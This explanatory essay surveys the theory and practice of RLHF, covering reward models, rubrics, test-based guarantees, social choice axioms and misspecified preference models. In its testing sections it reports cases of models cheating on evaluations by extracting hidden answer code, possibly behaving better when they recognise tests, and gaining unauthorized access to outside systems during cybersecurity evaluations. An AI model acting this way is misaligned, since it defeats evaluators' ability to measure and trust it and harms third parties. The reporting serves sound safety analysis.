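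Human comparisons usually come from a vendor. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches of labels for six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still adjusting the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Annotators often rate how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers generally reduce this rating to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. The responses should come from the current model or a closely related one, so new versions of the model need new labels. Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers using RLHF in production keep revising the data, reward models, safety policies and test prompts.

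Many teams new to RLHF use AI judges instead of human annotators because human data is hard to buy and use well. Written principles can guide human or AI labellers. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's annotators pages of instructions on ranking responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and in 2024 it published a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, has a model compare responses using a written list of principles. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the document its annotators worked from.

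A rubric turns general principles into a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A judge model marks each response against the criteria, and the weighted average becomes the reward, so nobody has to compare two responses. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge gives each criterion 0 to 4 points. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report earns 4, 2 and 0 points. Its rubric score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or 0.67. The full reward is

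0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search,

so losing 0.2 on the rubric costs as much as losing 0.5 on citations.

Some rewards need no judge, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or, in one of Lambert's examples, whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Developers can use the result as a reward. They can also create a comparison by pairing a response that meets the constraint with one the model wrote without seeing the constraint.

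*DEEPRUBRIC* trains on its rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simplified variant of PPO that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four reports score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the update makes the first report more likely and the last two less likely, and does not push the second either way. If all four score the same, their rewards have no effect on the update.

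The table matches each part to the nearest theorem.

| Part of training | Nearest theorem | What the theorem leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Zhu and colleagues' bound on estimation error | Training of the whole network; instructions that change between batches |
| Comparisons by an AI judge | The same bound | Whether the judge's preferences match people's |
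| Repeated rounds of labelling | Regret bounds for online algorithms | Pairs that nobody chose for their uncertainty |
| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues' proof that it shares RLHF's best policy | How close a trained network comes to that policy |
| Written principles | None | Everything from the document to the behaviour |
| Rubric scores | Reinforcement learning theory for a known reward | Whether the rubric measures quality; how to set the weights |
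| Checkable rewards | The same theory | Mistakes in the check; training of a large network |

AI judges fit the theorems' assumptions less well than the table suggests. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two options from how often verdicts on them disagree. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair provides no such disagreement, and repeating the question adds no information. Rubrics avoid this problem because the judge gives a score directly, but the size of the score then depends on how the rubric's author wrote and weighted the criteria.

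Developers have also dropped parts of the objective that most theorems analyse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains models on medical rubrics for 300 steps with no KL penalty. It does penalize length, with a deduction that starts at 4,096 tokens and grows steadily to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is a policy with a single response to each prompt. Developers would reject such a model, but they don't end up with it, presumably because they stop training long before the policy gets there. The number of steps and the learning rate therefore limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, as β does in the theorems.

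### What takes the place of proof

Developers test the model they have trained, usually on prompts they kept out of training. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, split 1,704 health prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing. It trained the same model on rubrics from two sources, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, and then scored three responses to each test prompt against rubrics written by experts.

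A test of this kind has a guarantee of its own. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the n test prompts are a random sample of those the model will face. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then puts the average test score within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 prompts and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.06. The bound requires no assumption about how people choose between responses, whether the model can represent the best policy, or whether training found the minimum of its loss. It is also the same for a model with ten weights as for one with billions. This may be the best argument that practitioners have. They too can rely on a theorem, and its assumptions are easier to meet.

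The guarantee weakens when developers use the same prompts to make choices. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best win rate or score on held-out prompts. In *Autorubric*'s run, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The paper reports the checkpoint from step 25, which scored highest of ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts. On those prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average length fell by a third.

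Stopping early was sensible, but the gain of 11 percentage points is probably somewhat overstated. A percentage measured on 81 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points. If the best of ten equally good checkpoints were chosen by such a percentage, luck alone would add about 8 points, assuming independent errors. The inflation is likely to be smaller here, because neighbouring checkpoints share many errors and *Autorubric* selected on the overall score. Measuring the gain on a fresh set of prompts would remove this inflation.

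*Rubricon* has a different weakness. The same AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored responses in training and in the final test. If training exploited a quirk of the judge, such as overrating confident wording, the test scores would rise too. The experts' rubrics reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

Collecting new labels helps when the data lack the coverage that the theorems assume. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those in the old data, and developers can use new comparisons to find where the reward model is wrong. They also collect evidence after release. ChatGPT has shown users responses from two test versions side by side, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Prompts from real users come closer to satisfying Hoeffding's assumption than any that developers prepare in advance, though the users who respond may not be typical, and the responses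 they rate highly may not be good for them.

### What the tests miss

Testing is poor at detecting rare failures. If a model passes 500 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 6,000 failures in a million conversations. A model can also distort the results by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

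The difficulty is greater when a company uses tests to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other risks, catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One step in its argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on evidence from earlier models, training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. It says each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. But a model that recognizes tests and behaves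 better in them could distort several of these lines of evidence at once, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal version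 of the report.

This objection is more fundamental than the one about rare failures, because adding prompts to a test does not help if the test would give much the same result whether the risk was low or high.

Searches for past failures can miss some too. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026),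 which dealt with the same model, METR drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict the review, because it happened in an evaluation, but Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

Practitioners can reply that no theorem about preference learning would have prevented any of this. A regret bound limits the average reward lost on the task it describes, and doesn't cover a misconfigured internet connection. Tests can also improve after a failure. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated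 reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already found both faults in testing and described them in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, but this did not prevent their consequences on the open internet.

The reply is reasonable as long as people notice failures and can recover from them. It becomes less reassuring as models improve, because Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement mainly on models' limited capabilities. Some of the tests that track those capabilities are also becoming less useful. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based evaluations for automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models already score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure much further progress.

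## The case that both sides aim at the wrong target

Theorists prove that a method approaches the policy with the highest average reward, and developers look for the policy with the highest win rate. Both treat people's judgements as measurements of quality on a single scale. Critics who draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, object that people often disagree because they want different things. If so, a proof of convergence is worth little, because people might not choose the policy the method converges to. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that maximum likelihood suits people who make noisy estimates of a common truth, but that annotators can also have legitimate differences over values. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but does not remove these differences.

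### What a single score does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers pool labels from people with different preferences and fit one Bradley-Terry reward, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

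The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged, which means that for every response a

sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of P(a over c),

where P(a over c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The right side is a's Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, because every term rises with r(a). The response with the highest score is therefore the one with the highest Borda count.

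*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can override a majority. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a Borda score of 7. Blue gets three votes against each rival, for a score of 6, and green scores 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

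The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They reproduce the Borda order but predict the wrong winner between red and blue.

| Comparison | Share of the five people | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested this case on Gemma 2 2b, a small language model from Google. They drew 2,048 comparisons from a population with these preferences, fitted a reward model, and trained a policy on it with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, the same procedure produced a policy that answered "blue", although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. The theorem thus holds for a trained network when there are three possible answers. The experiment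 is weaker evidence about open-ended text, where most responses are never compared with each other.

Red could still be the right answer, though, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.9 and their last 0. Red is then worth 0.94 on average and blue 0.6. If a second choice is worth only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue's is still 0.6. The rankings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which colour is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when something that affects people's choices is missing from the data, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited labels.

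Their own example concerns a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from a paragraph about the grants and 20% gain 20, including it adds 3.2 units per user on average. But answers with the paragraph lose four comparisons in five, so the trained chatbot leaves it out.

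Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores do rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The assumption about deviations is plausible when annotators are merely careless, but it fails when one response divides people much more than another, as the paragraph about grants does.

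Annotators can also disagree because their instructions differ. In a public dataset from Anthropic, they judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on all of them has no information about which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. The rate was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels, but that model was useless for judging helpfulness. Their remedy is to train a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, then judge the response by the bottom of its range. One version cut the rate to 13% and lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. They did not train a chatbot on any of these reward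 models.

### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have. Ge and colleagues test reward learning against two of them. Pareto optimality requires A to score higher than B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted scores to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can represent it.

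Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that a score is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that each person ranks responses by such a sum, with their own weights. They prove that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, violates both axioms for some populations.

A case built around the three responses at the core of their proof shows how a fit can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the features are detail and accuracy. Response A has 200 points of detail and 100 of accuracy, B has 100 of each, and C has none of either. D differs only slightly from C, with 1 point more accuracy and 0.8 points less detail. Seven people in ten value the two qualities equally. The other three dislike detail, and they would need two more points of accuracy to make up for each point of it.

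Everyone prefers D to C, but the people who dislike detail also prefer C to B, even though B is far more accurate. The fit uses one pair of weights for all these votes, and it gives accuracy only about 0.58 times the weight of detail. If detail has a weight of 1, D gains 0.58 over C for its extra point of accuracy and loses 0.8 for having less detail, so it scores lower than C. This mistake barely affects the loss because C and D are so similar. Equal weights would have given the majority's ranking of A, B, D, C, so the fit violates both axioms.

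*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* applies the same model to constitutional AI, where the voters are written principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity. A response that is better than another on every principle could therefore still get a lower reward.

Whether Pareto optimality fails depends on the features being fixed. A reward model that can give any score to any response ranks responses by Borda count, which always respects unanimity, so training the whole network may help. Majority consistency fails even then, as the example with five voters shows. A larger network also cannot fit cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three responses where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, each score would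 have to exceed the next by ln 2, but the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

Ge and colleagues first propose a repair that replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which secures majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They then design a more elaborate rule, based on how many rivals each response beats, that satisfies both. Dong and colleagues report a simpler repair by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), who reweight the Bradley-Terry loss to enforce both axioms.

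### Nash learning and the minimax winner

Another option is to give up on scores. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the probability that a person prefers one response to another and treats training as a game. Two players each choose a policy to produce a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The method looks for an equilibrium of this game, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is called the minimax winner, and Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used the same target for preferences without hidden scores.

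An equilibrium always exists if policies may mix responses. For the five voters, it is to answer "blue" every time. When preferences form a cycle, the minimax winner is a mixture. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 80% of the time. The minimax winner then answers A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it loses a little when it answers B and gains when it answers C, and the two cancel exactly. Its gains and losses also cancel against a rival that always answers B or always answers C, so every rival ties with it.

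Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, so it has that rule's properties. If some response beats every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner), the policy always gives that response. Adding an unpopular option such as green does not change the choice between red and blue. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty choose the same response.

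Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained such a policy without solving the game directly. They used an algorithm called SPO, which samples several responses from the policy and rewards each by its average win rate against the others. On the colour question, SPO converged to blue whether or not green was an option. On a three-way cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while PPO settled on green. The comparison favoured SPO somewhat, because SPO used the exact vote shares in the data and PPO used a fitted reward model.

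The minimax winner does not help the student who needs a Pell Grant, because when only two responses are possible, it always gives the one most people prefer, just as RLHF without a KL penalty does. Some researchers would rather have the policy reflect the division of opinion, so that the five voters would get blue 60% of the time and red 40%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a family of rules designed to give proportions like these, with a setting that shifts them towards the majority's choice. The rules do not satisfy pairwise majority consistency at any finite value of that setting. Developers therefore have to choose between targets, and a theorem about convergence to one of them does not show which to choose.

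### How much average utility is lost

Axioms show whether a method can go wrong but not how much harm results. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, treat axioms as one approach among several and recommend another idea from voting theory, called distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it for preference learning. They take the ratio of the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the learned policy. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations of users, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that users might get a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

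In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses by a Bradley-Terry formula based on those utilities. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. (Gölz and colleagues call this β, but here β is the weight of the KL penalty.) The table gives the distortion for large s. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this model.

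| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | Limited KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most about s²/4 | At least exponential in s; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, with one label per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

Even the best method has some distortion, because votes record strong preferences poorly. Take s = 10 and suppose that 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. The minority is nearly certain to vote for A, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. Every pair of responses then splits 50 to 50, so the votes don't distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is 0.048, five times that of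 any other response.

Nash learning achieves this limit because its policy wins at least half its comparisons with every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. That win rate limits how far its average utility can fall below the best, because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines whose slopes differ by a factor of about s/2. The guarantee holds whichever pairs people compared, as long as every pair had some chance of appearing. At s = 10, though, the guaranteed average utility is only a fifth of the best.

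RLHF's exponential figure comes from a more contrived case. Suppose nearly all comparisons are against a popular response C, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B. At s = 10, both A and B almost always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because of the few users who like it, so it gets a higher score than A. The KL limit rules out C, so RLHF chooses B, whose average utility is 0.0002. A's average utility is about 0.1, which is 500 times as high.

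Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the distortion comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They show that, for RLHF with capped rewards and a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows roughly like s × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the data distribution and the reference policy. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers come close to this condition when they label fresh responses from their own model, but may not when they reuse a public dataset of other models' responses.

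Developers' measurements have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that a lower-ranked model could be about s times as useful on average as the top one. Like all distortion figures, this is a worst case and does not estimate the error in the actual rankings.

### What the new target costs

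Nash learning needs more from its data than learning under the Bradley-Terry model, where pessimism gives a good policy as long as the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the DPO variant χPO, proves that such coverage is not enough under general preferences. Even if the data cover a minimax winner well, every algorithm can be left with a shortfall that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

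For example, suppose the data contain only responses A and B, in equal numbers, and people split evenly between them. A third response, C, never appears. In one world, people prefer A to C two times in three and always prefer C to B. Always answering A is then a minimax winner, and A makes up half of the data. In another world, the roles of A and B are swapped, so always answering B is a minimax winner. The comparisons look the same in both worlds, however many there are.

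If the learned policy always answers A and the other world is the true one, C beats it every time. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B loses to C two-thirds of the time in either world. The best mix is C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, and some rival still beats it 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model rules out this problem because if A and B tie, they have equal scores and so must do equally well against C.

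The data therefore need to show how the winner fares against the responses a rival might give, which for a language model could be almost any text. Collecting new comparisons during training helps, because the policy's latest responses can serve as the rival's, but the guarantee then depends on exploration.

### When each pair has one label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well despite failing such basic axioms because the failures require several people to judge the same pair, which developers rarely pay for. The paper assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Every vote share is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is the number of rivals it beats. A response that beats all the others gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. Under this assumption,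 RLHF therefore satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

The theorem is correct, but when each pair gets only one label, the "majority" is one person's verdict. Suppose that one randomly chosen member of the five-person group labels each pair of colours, with a new draw for each pair. Red always beats green. Red also beats blue 40% of the time, which gives it the most wins. Blue beats both rivals 36% of the time (60% × 60%). In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get equal scores. RLHF follows the labels every time, but it gives blue, which most of the group prefers, the top score only 36% of the time.

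InstructGPT's annotators each ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one person supplies the whole ranking, the Condorcet winner in the labels is that person's favourite. When each prompt has two responses, as in some public datasets, the theorem guarantees only that the labelled winner gets the higher score.

The assumption holds even less well when a reward model generalizes from one prompt to similar ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask for a favourite colour in slightly different words, and one random member of the group labels each pair for each prompt. A network that treats the prompts as alike is in effect trained on about 600 votes for blue over red, about 600 for blue over green, and 1,000 for red over green. The vote shares are fractions again, and red wins by Borda count. The theorem therefore applies better to a model that memorizes its labels than to one that generalizes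 from them.

Xiao and colleagues don't rely on the assumption holding in the future. They call the consistency of current RLHF "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels, and prove that even with one label per pair, RLHF violates Pareto optimality and majority consistency. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose recording only the majority's verdict and fitting the reward model to that. In the colour example, blue then has two wins, red one and green none, so blue comes first. With complete rankings from every annotator and no restriction on the scores, this method satisfies all four axioms they consider. However, it needs many more labels. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Ge and colleagues' result also still applies, so any rule that uses only majority verdicts can reverse a unanimous preference.

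## Do people's choices follow the assumed formula?

Voting examples show what can go wrong when developers pool people who disagree, but the Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong about a single annotator. It predicts exact win rates for pairs that the annotator has never seen. Suppose someone prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Odds multiply under the model, so odds of 3 to 2 and 7 to 3 give A odds of 7 to 2 over C, a win rate of 78%. With fifty responses, the model derives the win rates for all 1,225 pairs from 49 score gaps.

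Other assumptions about the same annotator predict less, or something slightly different.

| Assumption | Chance of preferring A to C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least half the time | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two pairs | At least 70% |
| Thurstone's model of 1927: one score per response, with normally distributed noise | 78.2% |
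| Bradley-Terry model | 77.8% |

Telling the last two rows apart would take more than 40,000 judgements of A against C, so the exact shape of the curve hardly matters here. Whether one score per response can explain the choices at all matters much more. Every model that adds independent noise from the same distribution to a single score per response satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so a violation counts against all of these models.

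### How to test it

Circular choices can occur even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, so counting them is not enough to test it. If the annotator above follows the model exactly and judges each pair once, the three answers have a 19% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which asks language models to choose between films, therefore compares the share of cycles with the shares expected from coin flips and from choices simulated using the fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

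A stricter test needs repeated judgements of every pair in a set of at least three. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that researchers usually assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. A small dataset then passes easily because it contains little evidence of any kind. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity is violated. It compares how well the data fit the best unrestricted win rates and the best win rates that violate weak transitivity. If the observed shares were 60%, 70% and 78%, about 21 judgements of each pair would confirm weak transitivity at the 5% level.

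With one label per pair, as in a typical preference dataset, the test statistic cannot exceed 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), but confirming an assumption requires a value of 4.23. Such a dataset therefore cannot confirm even the weakest assumption in the table, however many responses it contains. Toyoda has tried the test only on simulated data and leaves a version for strong transitivity to future work.

### What AI and human labels show

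AI judges are easier to study because researchers can ask them the same question many times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items in four tasks. The models decided which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers asked the questions in four wordings and with the items in both orders.

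For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. In the example above, if A beat C only 55% of the time, the shortfall would be 15 percentage points. Sampling noise also produces shortfalls, so they simulated choices from a fitted model in which a single ranking was correct. They then subtracted the average simulated shortfall from the measured one. The table gives the remaining shortfall when they held the wording and order fixed.

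| Task | Excess shortfall, lowest to highest model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.1 to 5.8 |
| Runaway car | 2.6 to 9.2 |
| City populations | 0.02 to 6.3 |
| Half-lives (six models) | 1.9 to 7.7 |

All the excesses were statistically significant, but the smallest ones mean little because the simulation uses an approximation that works best when the items have similar scores. Most averages are only a few points, so one score per item may still describe many of the choices fairly well. But individual failures can be large. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

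Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. A mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. Some of the rankings reflect confusion rather than values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Switching between rankings also can't be the whole explanation, because the fitted mixture for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas contained only one ranking, and those answers still fell 3.3 points short of strong transitivity.

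The evidence on people is less direct. Psychologists have reported intransitive choices since at least Amos Tversky's work in 1969, but few preference datasets contain the repeated labels that a test requires. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes on the car dilemmas and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. But those votes came from many people, so disagreement between them could produce this result even if each person were consistent.

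Disagreement rates can't settle whether choices follow the formula either. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), quotes an agreement score (κ) of about 0.65 between annotators. If both answers are equally common, two annotators agree about 82% of the time. Guo treats the figure as evidence that choice probabilities deviate from the Bradley-Terry model by 0.08 to 0.12. But two annotators would also agree 82% of the time with no deviation at all, if everyone followed the model and preferred A to B with a probability of 0.9 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

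### What a wrong formula costs

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected regret of a learned policy into two main parts. One comes from having a limited number of labels, n, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The other is the regret of the policy the method would learn from unlimited labels. This part is zero if the assumed model is right, but more data won't remove it if the model is wrong.

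Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, measured such an error in simulation. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a description of a robot arm about to push a cube past an object it must not touch, then gave a probability to each of 12 possible outcomes. The researchers found the true probabilities by simulating each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. After training on such probabilities, the model's estimate of the chance of a hazard was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

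Training then continued with comparisons. For each one, a judge drew an outcome that had occurred and preferred whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. With 64 comparisons per situation, Bradley-Terry training raised the probability assigned to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs from 0.8% to 39% with one set of comparisons and to 43% with another. Using 1,024 comparisons gave similar results. A loss that took the judge's rule into account kept this probability below 1% with the same comparisons.

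A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When it lands on the left, the judge ranks left first, middle second, and right last. When it lands on the right, the ranking is reversed. Each outcome therefore wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three a probability of one third, even though the cube never lands in the middle. Before training, Shi and colleagues computed the best fit for their own task and predicted that 37.9% of the probability would go to outcomes that never occur.

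Because of this error, the robot wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, at the hazard threshold the researchers had chosen before this training. Most of the loss of utility depended on four physically impossible outcomes that counted as hazards. Without them, training still moved about 29 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred, but the loss of utility averaged less than 1 point. The study covers only one model and one kind of judge. It also uses comparisons to learn how often things happen, whereas chatbot developers usually use them for other purposes.

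### Whether a larger reward model helps

A reward model with more features can distinguish more responses, but it still gives each one a single score. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as identical, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can match.

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057 per comparison. If the reward model's only input is a single feature that A and C share, the cycle averages out to even odds, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057.

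Dong and colleagues tested simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot replies. In all four, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions to the representation. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The joke and sushi data can't show whether individuals are inconsistent, because one person's ratings or ranking cannot contain a cycle. All the cycles in those datasets come from combining different people's preferences.

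They conclude that the largest representation may not be the best. This does not follow if each representation contains the previous one, as their theory assumes, because the larger model doesn't have to use the extra features. Its lowest achievable loss can't be higher than the smaller model's, so any rise in total loss would have to come from the fitting. It is sounder to conclude that cycles leave some loss that no representation removes.

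### The claimed jump from n log n to n²

Guo claims a much larger cost. The task is to rank n responses whose scores differ by at least Δ. According to Guo's theorems, about n log n/Δ² comparisons are enough if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, but any deviation γ, however small, raises the number to the order of n²/γ². The assumed choice probability is

P(A over B) = (1 − γ) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + γ × q(A, B),

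where an adversary picks q for each pair, anywhere from 0 to 1, to hide the ranking. In Guo's simulations with 100 responses, the number of comparisons needed rose from 1,847 with γ = 0 to 15,329 with γ = 0.01. With 500 responses it rose from 19,412 to 387,241.

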